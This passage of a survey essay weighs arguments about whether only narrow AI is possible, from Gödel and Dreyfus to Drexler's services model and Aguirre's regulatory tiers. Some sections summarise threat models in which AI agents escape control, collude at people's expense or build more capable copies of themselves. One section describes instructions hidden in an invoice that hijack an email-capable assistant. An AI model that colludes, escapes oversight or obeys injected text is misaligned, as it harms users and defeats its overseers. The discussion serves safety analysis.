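Goldfeder and colleagues responded in their paper that they weren't confusing the two ideas, because humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

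They are right that ability in principle isn't enough, since a laptop is also an approximate Turing machine and nobody calls it generally intelligent. The relevant measure is how much a system can learn in a realistic time from a realistic amount of data, which is close to Chollet's definition and to their own.

But the point about the tiny fraction is weaker than it sounds. With 20 yes/no inputs, there are about a million possible combinations, and the number of rules for labelling those combinations has more than 300,000 digits. Nearly all these rules are patternless lists of a million answers. Any possible learner could only memorise such a list, so failing to generalise from it isn't a blind spot. Chess, echolocation and statistics with hundreds of variables are much better evidence of human limits, because they have patterns that animals or machines can use and people mostly can't.

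The two camps are closer on what AI still lacks than their quarrel suggests. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead the development of Google's Gemini models, said that today's models reason more and more generally but still can't learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. He would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. Goldfeder and colleagues would object to the term AGI, but they too think the ability to learn new things is what matters.

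### No ceiling on narrow machines

The argument that all intelligence is specialised supports the claim that no other kind of AI is possible only if "general" means doing well at every computable task. No person or machine will ever do that, so by this definition even a machine that could take over every human job would be narrow. If "general" instead means having roughly the range of abilities that people have, then people show that such a range is possible. Goldfeder and colleagues offer no reason why a machine couldn't have it too.

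Goldfeder and colleagues' goal is a system that could learn to outperform people at anything people do, which they think is potentially achievable. They would describe this system as specialised, but it would exceed most definitions of AGI, including the one Chen and colleagues use. They suggest that it may need many specialised parts, but that wouldn't make the whole system narrow.

Their point about resources doesn't set a ceiling either. A family doctor knows less about hearts than a cardiologist, but family doctors exist and are very useful. A specialised system might likewise always beat a general one at its own task, but that wouldn't prevent anyone from building the general one.

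If anything, the view that people are narrow fits Bostrom's argument that the human level isn't special, and gives us reason to expect machines to surpass it. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend aiming AI at tasks where human judgement is systematically poor, such as statistics with many variables, because machines could do much better there.

The claim that all intelligence is specialised is therefore no reason to worry less about very capable AI. LeCun's own argument for worrying less is that being intelligent doesn't make a system want to dominate anyone. He may be right, but that argument doesn't depend on whether intelligence is specialised or general.

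## Is general intelligence impossible for a machine?

Anyone who accepts that people have a broad range of abilities, but believes that narrow AI is the only kind possible, must explain why machines can't have that range. Philosophers and scientists have offered explanations for more than 60 years, drawing on logic, the role of the body in human skill, and the mathematics of complex systems and of learning.

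### What "impossible" can mean

People who argue that general intelligence is impossible for a machine use "impossible" in at least four senses, and how much an argument proves depends on which sense its author means.

| Meaning | Example | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Logically impossible: it contradicts itself or proven mathematics | A program that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running | Nothing |
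| Physically impossible: it conflicts with the laws of nature | A perpetual motion machine | The discovery that the laws are wrong |
| Intractable: a method exists but takes far too long | Finding the shortest route through any large set of towns, as far as anyone knows | A faster method, an easier version of the problem, or a good enough approximate answer |
| Beyond present methods: nobody knows how to do it yet | Powered flight in 1800 | An invention |

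Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as the square. On a computer that performs a billion steps per second, a problem that takes n² steps at size n can be solved in a hundred-thousandth of a second at size 100. A problem that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 13 days at size 50 and about 40 trillion years at size 100. Most claims that a problem is intractable rest on the conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have answers that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

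An intractable problem is a set of many cases, some of which may be easy. For example, the shortest route through a set of towns is easy to find if they all lie along one straight road.

If general intelligence were logically or physically impossible for a machine, narrow AI would be the only kind possible. Intractability would support that conclusion in practice, provided that engineers actually have to solve the intractable problem. A limit of present methods wouldn't support it at all.

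*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts doubts about language models along similar lines. Some sceptics think no computer could produce language at a human level, some think a computer could but would take too long, and others think no model could learn to do so from a realistic amount of data. A few think producing language isn't a matter of computation. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of these arguments, including some that sound more absolute, are really about what a model can learn.

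### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The most ambitious attempt to prove that general intelligence is logically impossible for a machine uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which use mechanical rules to derive statements from a fixed set of starting assumptions. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

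Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system S that covers basic arithmetic, a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when S can't prove it. If S proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists. That contradicts G, so S would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is true.

The philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument against thinking machines in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later work. In outline, it goes like this:

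1. A machine that proves statements about numbers is equivalent to some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, there is a true statement G that S can't prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something the machine can't.
5. The same reasoning works against every machine, so no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

The problem is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if S is consistent, and S can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that S is consistent. That may be reasonable for a short textbook system, but a system equivalent to a whole human mind would be enormously complicated, and nobody knows how to show that it never contradicts itself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper appeared.

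A mathematician's confidence in a claim does not prove it. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic as a foundation for arithmetic. In 1902, when the second volume of his work was already with the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction in the system.

Nobody has shown that human reasoning as a whole is consistent, and most people hold some beliefs that conflict. Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems, so it can't rule out a machine that reasons as inconsistently as we do. The computing pioneer Alan Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman both doubted arguments that treat people as infallible, according to *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019).

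If human reasoning is consistent, people may have the same kind of blind spot as machines. In a 1962 reply to Lucas, C. H. Whiteley offered a sentence along these lines: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it's true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. This limit doesn't show that he lacks general intelligence.

Penrose also thinks the brain relies on a physical process that no ordinary computer can reproduce, possibly one described by an undiscovered theory of quantum gravity. This could be true even if the argument from Gödel fails. But it would need evidence from physics and neuroscience, and few neuroscientists are convinced.

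Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would give little support to the claim that narrow AI is the only kind possible. Each machine would be unable to prove certain peculiar statements about numbers, but it could still keep accounts, diagnose illnesses and learn new jobs.

### Dreyfus on skill and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from everyday skills instead of logic. When he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most AI researchers wrote programs that applied explicit rules to explicit facts. His argument was roughly this:

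1. Human intelligence depends on practical skill, which we acquire by having bodies and living among other people.
2. This skill relies on a background of know-how that nobody can fully write down as rules and facts.
3. A computer can only apply explicit rules to explicit facts.
4. So a computer can't have human intelligence.

The rule that a driver should stop at a red light needs exceptions for when a police officer waves the traffic through and when the light is stuck on red. The second exception needs a rule for deciding when a light is stuck, which depends on how long lights usually take, whether other drivers are moving, and so on. Experienced drivers handle these cases without consulting a list of rules, and Dreyfus thought no such list would ever be complete.

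He was largely right about the programs of his time. Hand-written rules worked well in small, well-defined fields but failed outside them.

Learned systems undermine the third premise. A neural network follows explicit rules, but these are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not about traffic or faces. Nobody has written down satisfactory rules for recognising a cat in a photograph, yet networks learned to do it from examples. So even if Dreyfus is right that nobody can write our know-how down, it doesn't follow that a computer can't acquire it.

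In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks didn't need explicit rules, but doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as people do unless it had a body and needs like ours. Language models have since weakened this reply too, because people with bodies wrote the text these models learn from, and it contains much practical knowledge about objects, places and other people.

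Text doesn't contain everything. Hardly anyone has written down exactly how hard to grip a wet glass, so a model may never learn this from text. But engineers can give a machine cameras, hands and practice so that it could learn such things directly. This suggests that physical skills may come later than office skills, not that machines can never have them.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related worry about deciding what is relevant. Suppose a chess player's opponent storms out of the room. The player may wonder why, connect it with a remark from last week, and later use the scene in a novel. Any belief could matter to any other, and checking them all would take far too long. Computer scientists have shown that a general version of this "frame problem" is intractable. But Guerzhoy points out that nobody claims people always solve it exactly. They often overlook things that matter,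 so a machine could do the same and still have human-level ability.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think Dreyfus reached the right conclusion without the mathematics to support it. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), they try to supply the mathematics, and they mean their conclusion to cover neural networks and any other software that anyone might invent. They say that engineers will never build a machine with the general abilities of a crow, let alone a person. Slightly simplified, their argument is:

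1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

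They define a complex system as one with many parts, whose behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and which can't be averaged over space and time without losing important information. Turbulence in a fluid is one of their simplest examples. They argue that even an approximate model of a complex system soon fails, because its errors grow exponentially.

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they haven't shown AGI to be impossible in that way. A perpetual motion machine would break well-established physical laws, and no known law forbids AGI. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean a mathematical impossibility, such as Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. But they offer no comparable proof for complex systems. Most of their evidence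 shows that existing methods fail, and they often write of "known" or "available" models. Rapaport concludes that they have shown, at most, a limit of present methods.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate the reply that someone might invent better mathematics. They answer that this would have to be a bigger advance than calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never happen. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and adds that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either. He also points out that Thurner and colleagues, whom Landgrebe and Smith cite as experts on complex systems, reject the idea that such systems are beyond understanding and describe them as algorithmic.

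Rapaport's other main objection is that AGI doesn't require emulating the brain. Emulating a system means copying how it works inside, while simulating it, in his terms, means only producing the same results. There is no standard human brain to copy, and people vary a lot in ability. A machine would only have to perform somewhere within the human range, by any method. Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of AGI seems to allow this, because it includes machines that cope with the world about as well as people do. They say they consider and reject the alternatives to emulation, but their whole argument depends on that rejection.

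Engineers have built chess programs that beat every human player, although nobody has a model that reliably predicts what those players will do. The players' brains are as complex as anyone's, and even Maia-3, which predicts the moves people will make, is often wrong.

A defender of the argument could answer that chess has simple, fixed rules, and Landgrebe and Smith agree that AI can do very well in such fields. Conversation is a better test of the argument. They claimed that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network that responds appropriately in any conversation. Language models can now discuss almost any subject, although their developers trained them on text and never modelled a brain.

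These models do make mistakes, and Landgrebe and Smith think mistakes rule out general intelligence. They cite a system that gives a routine reply to an urgent cry for help, or that doesn't get a pun. Rapaport answers that people do these things too. People also drive imperfectly, and a self-driving car could have fewer serious accidents than human drivers without a mathematical proof that it is safe.

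He goes further and argues that incomplete models may be necessary. A person who tried to consider every detail of a room before crossing it would never move. Both people and machines have to ignore most of the world to act in it, so a perfect model might not be an advantage.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that errors grow, but this rules out less than they suppose. Small errors grow until weather forecasts are nearly useless after a couple of weeks, yet a computer can still simulate a year of realistic weather, with plausible storms and seasons, that never happens. Similarly, nobody may ever be able to predict what a particular person will say next month, but this doesn't prevent a machine from saying sensible things.

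The argument is much stronger against plans to copy an individual's mind into a computer, which Landgrebe and Smith also discuss, because the whole aim there is to match a particular brain. In *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, Ozkirli (2025) argues that the brain's complexity may limit how well scientists can link its activity to behaviour, which gives some independent reason to expect difficulty. An engineer who only wants a capable machine can avoid the problem by not copying the brain.

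### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make an argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that is easier to assess because they present it as a theorem. They accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a kind of computation, and therefore that AGI is possible in principle. But they claim to prove that creating it by learning from human behaviour is intractable, and they conclude that no AI system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind.

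They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can collect examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or bias. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A that fits in her computer's memory and satisfies

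Pr[ A(s) ∈ B_s ] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, and n is the largest number of bits needed to describe one.
- A(s) is what the program does in that situation.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might display in situation s.
- |B_s| / |B| is the program's chance of success if it picks a behaviour at random.
- ε(n) is the margin by which it has to beat chance. The margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

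Suppose there are 1,000 possible replies to a remark, and a person might give any of 10 of them. A program that picks at random gives a humanlike reply 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. She also doesn't have to find such a program every time she tries, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible. If even this easier problem is intractable, the real one looks hopeless.

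The proof has three steps:

1. A tractable method for AI-by-Learning would also give a tractable method for a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance.
2. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.
3. So AI-by-Learning is intractable.

In the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, someone receives examples of strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, efficient program can predict every label correctly or no short program can do noticeably better than guessing. They must say which is true. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that this problem is intractable, even though the two cases are so different that it sounds easy.

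Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it several times on the labelled strings, treating each string as a "situation" and each label as a "behaviour", and then test the resulting programs on new strings. If the best of them clearly beat guessing, a good program must exist. If none did, there almost certainly isn't one. She would then have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so she can't have such a method.

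Van Rooij and colleagues infer that today's AI systems are "decoys", which seem humanlike in casual tests but must be wrong in an exponentially large number of situations. They think the same applies to separate abilities such as language or reasoning. They also argue that building the mind one part at a time can't help, because quickly building the parts and putting them together would be a quick way to build the whole.

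Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the first step. Dr. Ingenia's method is supposed to work on examples of human behaviour, but the labelled strings in Perfect-vs-Chance need not come from human behaviour. Her method might therefore fail on them while working very well on people, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof rules out a fast method that can learn from any efficiently generated data, and computer scientists already knew that such a method was unlikely to exist.

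Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the same steps to tasks that machines can learn. If "situation" means a photograph from the ImageNet test and "behaviour" means its label, the steps "prove" that learning to label the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do this years ago. The steps would also "prove" that no program could quickly learn to tell bright images from dark ones, though this is trivially easy.

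Photographs are learnable because they have structure, and human behaviour has structure too. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. A proof that nobody can learn human behaviour would have to describe this structure mathematically and show that it doesn't help enough. A result about every possible problem, like the no-free-lunch theorem, implies little about the particular problems people face.

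Van Rooij has answered part of this objection. Guerzhoy reports that she considers it significant that the proof allows only data that an efficient process can generate, rather than completely arbitrary data. Human behaviour would meet this condition if thinking is an efficient computation, but so would a great deal of other data. The output of a cryptographic hash function, for instance, is quick to compute but designed to be extremely hard to reverse. Nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles such output.

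One possible way to repair the argument is to point out that people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including methods of encryption, so some human behaviour might be unlearnable after all. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the data includes the person's intermediate steps, or computer code for the same algorithm. If the data leaves out something essential, such as a secret key, no learner could predict the result, but neither could another person.

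Even if its proof were sound, the theorem wouldn't show that narrow AI is the only kind possible. Dr. Ingenia's program gets credit only for behaviour that a person might display, so a brilliant chess move that no human would consider would count as a failure. The proof would therefore limit how well machines can imitate people, not how capable they can become.

Existing systems seem to imitate people better than the theorem suggests. A typical chess position has around 30 legal moves, so a random guess would match a human player's choice about 3% of the time, whereas Maia-3 matches it 57% of the time. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns how difficulty grows as situations get more complicated, because chess is a limited domain. But van Rooij and colleagues also say that real AI systems fail to meet even the low standard they set. That is hard to believe of language models, which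 predict human writing far better than chance on almost any subject.

The journal that published the original proof accepted Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. He doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. They may also be right that AI systems often fail in ways people don't, since researchers can observe this without any theorem.

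### What the brain proves

As far as anyone can tell, the human brain obeys the same laws of physics as everything else. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, and even Searle described our bodies and brains as machines. So general intelligence, in the sense of a human range of abilities, is physically possible, and any argument that would rule it out for all physical systems must contain a mistake.

The existence of brains doesn't show that engineers can build something equivalent. But birds showed that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and the engineers who built the first ones didn't copy birds closely. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

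Guerzhoy also uses the history of life to argue against intractability. A physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is an intractable problem, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He thinks it would be easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such a coincidence.

This argument isn't conclusive, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where the coincidence had happened. Evolution also had billions of years and an immense number of organisms, which no company has. Children provide better evidence. A child learns to behave like a person within about 20 years, from far less language than a language model reads. Learning human behaviour is therefore tractable for at least one kind of learner, though its brain has already been shaped by evolution. We don't know how much that evolved starting point contributes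 to the child's learning, or how hard it would be for engineers to find an equally good one.

The example of the brain also doesn't settle whether a digital computer can be intelligent. Some philosophers, such as Gualtiero Piccinini, think the brain computes only in a broader sense than Turing's. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, a post on the philosophy site The Brains Blog, doubts that any general theory of computation will apply to the brain. It accepts that scientists can build computer models of formulas used to describe the brain, such as one for detecting edges in an image.

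The claim that narrow AI is the only possible kind depends on whether a computer can match what the brain does, even if the brain's activity isn't itself a computation. A storm isn't a computation, but a computer can calculate where it will probably go tomorrow. A simulated storm produces no real rain, but the output of much mental work is information, and a correct tax return is just as useful whether or not the process that produced it resembles human thought.

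Penrose could still be right that the brain depends on a process no ordinary computer can reproduce. If so, digital computers might never match us at everything, but engineers might learn to build another kind of machine that uses the same process. The claim that only narrow AI is possible would then be true of computers but not of machines in general. To support even this limited claim, someone would have to identify an ability that people have and prove that no computer could match it. Rapaport has examined several attempts to show that some part of thinking can't be computed, and found no proof in any of them.

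## Could a society rely on narrow systems alone?

If nothing in logic or physics keeps AI narrow, it will stay narrow only if people build specialised systems and keep using them once general ones are available. Some researchers think we should do this. Sceptics expect many narrow systems to add up to a general one, or companies to abandon them for something more useful.

### Tools that only give advice

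In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of superintelligent AI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but isn't trying to achieve anything in the world.

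In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both work out which action would best achieve some aim, such as reaching the airport on time. The tool then shows its user the best options and stops, while the agent carries out the action, as a self-driving taxi does. Karnofsky thought even a very intelligent AI could work like Google Maps, so that people would see its plans before acting on them.

A tool in this sense isn't necessarily narrow. A system that gave good advice on every subject would be extremely general but not autonomous. But the same pressures that favour agents over tools also favour general systems over narrow ones. Later proposals for limiting AI also borrow Karnofsky's term.

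Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, calling such a system a planning oracle. One difficulty is that complicated plans are hard to check. A driver can quickly see whether a route goes through the wrong town, but a plan for ending a recession might have thousands of consequences, and the system would have to choose which ones to show. People who follow the plan without understanding it make the final decision only in name.

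In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen made an economic argument against relying on tools. He argued that agents act faster because they don't wait for a person. A trading program that needs approval for every purchase will lose to one that buys at once. He also argued that agents can become more intelligent because they can choose what to look at, what to try and where to use their computation. A programming agent, for example, runs its code, sees the error and tries again, while a tool waits for the user to report the error. The agent's developer can also train it on the results.

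Developments since 2016 mostly support Gwern. OpenAI's o3, for example, learned during training to test its own programs. But his argument is about autonomy, and an autonomous system can still be narrow, as AlphaGo Zero was. The argument is also weaker where speed matters little. A surgeon still has to explain an operation and get the patient's consent, so a system that could decide to operate a minute sooner would save no time.

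### General ability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a future with very capable AI but no single general agent at its centre. He objected to the habit of imagining advanced AI as a mind with goals. He preferred to view AI systems as products of research and development that provide services, meaning tasks done for people.

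The slides for his talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) set out the argument in a few steps:

1. AI systems are products of research and development.
2. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, and AI can automate them.
3. Automating them makes it easier to develop better AI, which can then automate more of them.
4. This eventually leads to services for nearly everything people want done, including the development of new services.

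Suppose a hospital wants to read a new kind of scan. One service collects old scans and the diagnoses that doctors confirmed. Another designs and trains a network, and a third tests it on patients from a different hospital. None of these services can read the new scan, and none does any planning beyond its own task, but together they produce a specialist model that can read it.

Drexler concludes that a comprehensive set of AI services would provide the generality that the "G" in AGI stands for. He is right if generality means the range of tasks a system can do or learn to do, because the collection could learn almost anything even though each part is narrow. Agents would still exist, but he explained in a talk at the conference EA Global (2018) that they would be products made for particular purposes, and that the process of improvement wouldn't depend on them.

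Such a society would rely on narrow systems alone only in the sense that each component was narrow. It could still change quickly, and its AI could exceed human level. Shah (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, summarises the model as allowing an intelligence explosion (rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI) before anyone builds a single general agent.

Relying on narrow systems is attractive because people could inspect and replace the parts. A hospital that distrusted its testing service could hire another one. But Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, raises the worry that malicious people would misuse even good services. A service that designs medicines for anyone who asks might also design poisons. Richard Ngo, who discussed Drexler's model with him over several months, called the ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*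 (2019) but was sceptical of many of the conclusions.

### Why one system might beat many

Separate services lose information when they pass work to each other. Suppose a company in a dispute with a foreign supplier uses one service to translate the letters, one to check the contract and one to examine the accounts. In one letter, the supplier hints politely that it is short of money. The translation service renders the hint accurately, but the legal service was built to look for broken clauses and doesn't flag it. The accounting service could have connected the hint with some odd invoices, but it never receives the letter. A single model that processed all the documents might make that connection at once.

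Generalists may also learn better. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the leading AI systems are generalists because learning about many fields lets a system reason by analogy between them. This is a significant concession, because the paper criticises AI companies' current direction.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a similar choice that economists have studied in human organisations. A company can buy parts from a supplier or take the supplier over, and theory predicts a takeover when it is hard to write down exactly what the supplier must deliver. By the same reasoning, separate AI services should work well for jobs that are easy to describe, such as converting a file, and badly for jobs such as giving sensible advice.

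However, integration can let a single security breach do more damage. In 2023, foreign intruders broke into Microsoft's cloud services and compromised several American institutions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that because the services were so closely connected, the breach may have put all of Microsoft's customers at risk, including those who used only a few of the services. A society that ran on one general model could have the same problem on a larger scale.

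### Services in 2026

Drexler's description of how people would organise AI has been fairly accurate so far. Companies sell AI as a service and offer agents for jobs such as programming or answering customers. Many agents call other software and sometimes pass part of the work to a different model. AI companies also use their models to help develop new ones, as he expected.

The systems behind these services are much less like his model. Most new AI services don't need their own cycle of data collection, design and training, because a company can write instructions for an existing general-purpose model. Relins and Birks (2026) describe this change in British policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. The model that drafts an officer's e-mails can also summarise a witness statement or sort reports about vulnerable people by urgency, and each new use takes little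 more than writing a prompt.

Relins and Birks warn that a product's tailored design can make it look narrow when the model inside is general. A tool for summarising witness statements may have one button and a police logo, but it still has the general model's learned biases and its ability to produce plausible explanations. Someone who counted products in 2026 might therefore conclude that narrow AI was thriving, even though many of those products share a few very broad models.

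### Could narrow systems collude?

Bengio and colleagues think an AI system could escape human control only if it had intelligence, the means to act in the world, and goals. A narrow agent lacks some of the intelligence it would need. They suggest that a general system without goals could generate training data for a narrow agent in a carefully chosen field. If the agent learned nothing about persuasion or hacking, it couldn't escape control by itself, even if it was superhuman at its job.

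Several narrow agents together might have the skills that a single one lacks. One might be good at finding security flaws, another at persuading people, and a third at moving money. Bengio and colleagues argue that if two agents could achieve their goals more easily by cooperating at people's expense, it would be rational for them to do so, even if nobody had programmed them to collude. The researchers also worry that a narrow agent might find a way to create a more capable version of itself.

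This game-theoretic argument assumes the agents have goals that could conflict with people's interests, some way to communicate, and enough understanding to see how another agent could help. AlphaFold has none of these, so even a thousand such predictors could not conspire. The warning applies mainly to narrow agents that make plans and exchange messages.

Drexler is more optimistic. He argued in his report that people could easily prevent collusion between question-answering systems, for example by using systems with different designs and knowledge, and by restricting what they remember and whom they communicate with. These measures are sensible, but an economy of services depends on systems passing work to one another, which the restrictions would hinder. Diversity is also harder to achieve when many services use the same model. Bengio and colleagues think collusion is particularly likely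 between copies of one system, because the copies may have the same goals.

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. It could check each action a narrow agent proposed and block those too likely to cause harm. It would need very broad knowledge to judge actions in many fields, so they don't recommend relying on narrow systems alone and would accept a general system if it had no goals.

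### Aguirre's gates

Aguirre also wants to restrict combinations of properties instead of banning generality outright. He argues that governments should "close the gates" to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and encourage companies to build tools that lack at least one of the three or can be shown to be controllable.

His plan starts with limits on computation. Governments would prohibit any model that took more than 10^27 arithmetic operations to train, which was more than any existing model had used when he published the plan in March 2025. They would also prohibit running a system at more than 10^20 operations per second. Specialist models could stay well under these caps, since AlphaFold took about 1/100,000 of the computation that GPT-4 did.

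Aguirre admits that the caps are crude and, unless quite low, probably wouldn't prevent an AGI capable of serious disruption. So he adds tiers, with stricter requirements for more dangerous combinations. A "safety case" in the table is a documented argument that a system's risks are acceptably low.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | No requirement | No requirement |
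| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees limited risk, plus controls such as an off switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either computation cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

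In his examples, AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, GPT-4 only in generality, and a self-driving car in autonomy. OpenAI's o3 is strong in intelligence and clearly general, so it would be in at least tier 2. He adds that some narrow systems, such as an expert system for virology, deserve more scrutiny than their tier implies.

Passing these laws could take years, so Aguirre would change the liability rules first. Normally, someone who sues a company has to show it was at fault. The developer of a system strong in all three properties would instead face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if it had been careful. Every company involved in making or running the system would share responsibility, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. The ordinary rules would apply if the developer showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable,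 or that it used far less computation than the caps allow. Aguirre hopes most companies would then find full AGI too risky to build.

Besides narrow systems, he would permit general systems that only answer questions and general systems at about human level. He also suggests a compromise in which a developer uses half its computation for general training and the other half for training in a few chosen fields. The resulting system might be superhuman in those fields and have nearly human general knowledge.

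Aguirre acknowledges that the three properties are hard to keep apart. A highly capable general system may be easy to turn into an agent, even if its developer sells it only as an adviser. A user can ask it what an agent would do next, have ordinary software carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. To claim that a system is passive, a developer would have to show that it stays passive after modifications like this.

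### Easier to specify and test

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a different reason for choosing narrow systems, which is that engineers can say precisely what such systems should do. Their example is SHA-256, a procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, which serves as the file's fingerprint. It does nothing else, so experts have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and much modern software now relies on it.

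A narrow component also needs fewer permissions. A model that reads invoices has to receive the invoice and return some numbers, but it doesn't need the internet, a camera or anyone's e-mail account. If an attacker hides instructions in an invoice, the worst result may be a wrong number, but if a general assistant that can send e-mails reads the same invoice, the attacker might use it to spread spam. General models also accept long inputs, which give attackers more room for malicious text.

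Relins and Birks argue for testing. Before engineers can train a system to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, they have to define the prediction and collect past cases. They can then count the system's mistakes and compare error rates across ethnic groups. Most of this work is needed to make the system function, so the evidence about safety is partly a by-product.

A summary of a witness statement can't be checked against a single right answer. Every sentence in it may be accurate even though it leaves out a detail that would have cleared a suspect. A police force can use an AI summariser without collecting any test cases, which saves work but means that nobody has to measure how often it leaves out such details. Relins and Birks, whose paper has not yet been peer reviewed, want police forces to pause operational use of general models until there is adequate evidence, and to prefer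 the simplest technology that can do the task.

Narrow systems are still not safe by default. Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice, where researchers have found unequal error rates and biased data. Testing can reveal these problems, but someone has to run the tests and act on the results.

Some narrow tasks are also very hard to specify. El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that a full description might take more than a million lines of code, or people may disagree about the right result, as they do about which posts a social network should remove. They suggest specifying who decides and how, as a constitution does for laws. In one project, a food charity's donors, recipients, volunteers and staff all had a say in the rules that software used to allocate donations.

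A task that is easy to name may still require broad knowledge to do reliably. Driving is a single task, but a driver has to understand that a child may follow a ball into the road. Aguirre writes that a small, narrow system can drive a car fairly well but needs extensive knowledge of the world to become safe enough. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn that a tool can be so well adapted to one setting that it fails when the setting changes.

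### Where would the law draw the line?

Any rule that treats narrow and general systems differently needs a test to separate them. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, calls a model general-purpose if it displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. This definition applies however the company markets the model, so a general model still counts as general when someone puts it inside a product that does only one thing.

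"Significant generality" is still vague, so the European Commission published a guideline in July 2025. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from written descriptions. Both criteria are only indicative. A model trained to transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather could exceed the computation threshold and still count as narrow, because it does only one kind of task.

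The guideline can also miss models that are fairly general. A common estimate is that training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of text. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, which had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens, therefore took roughly

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22

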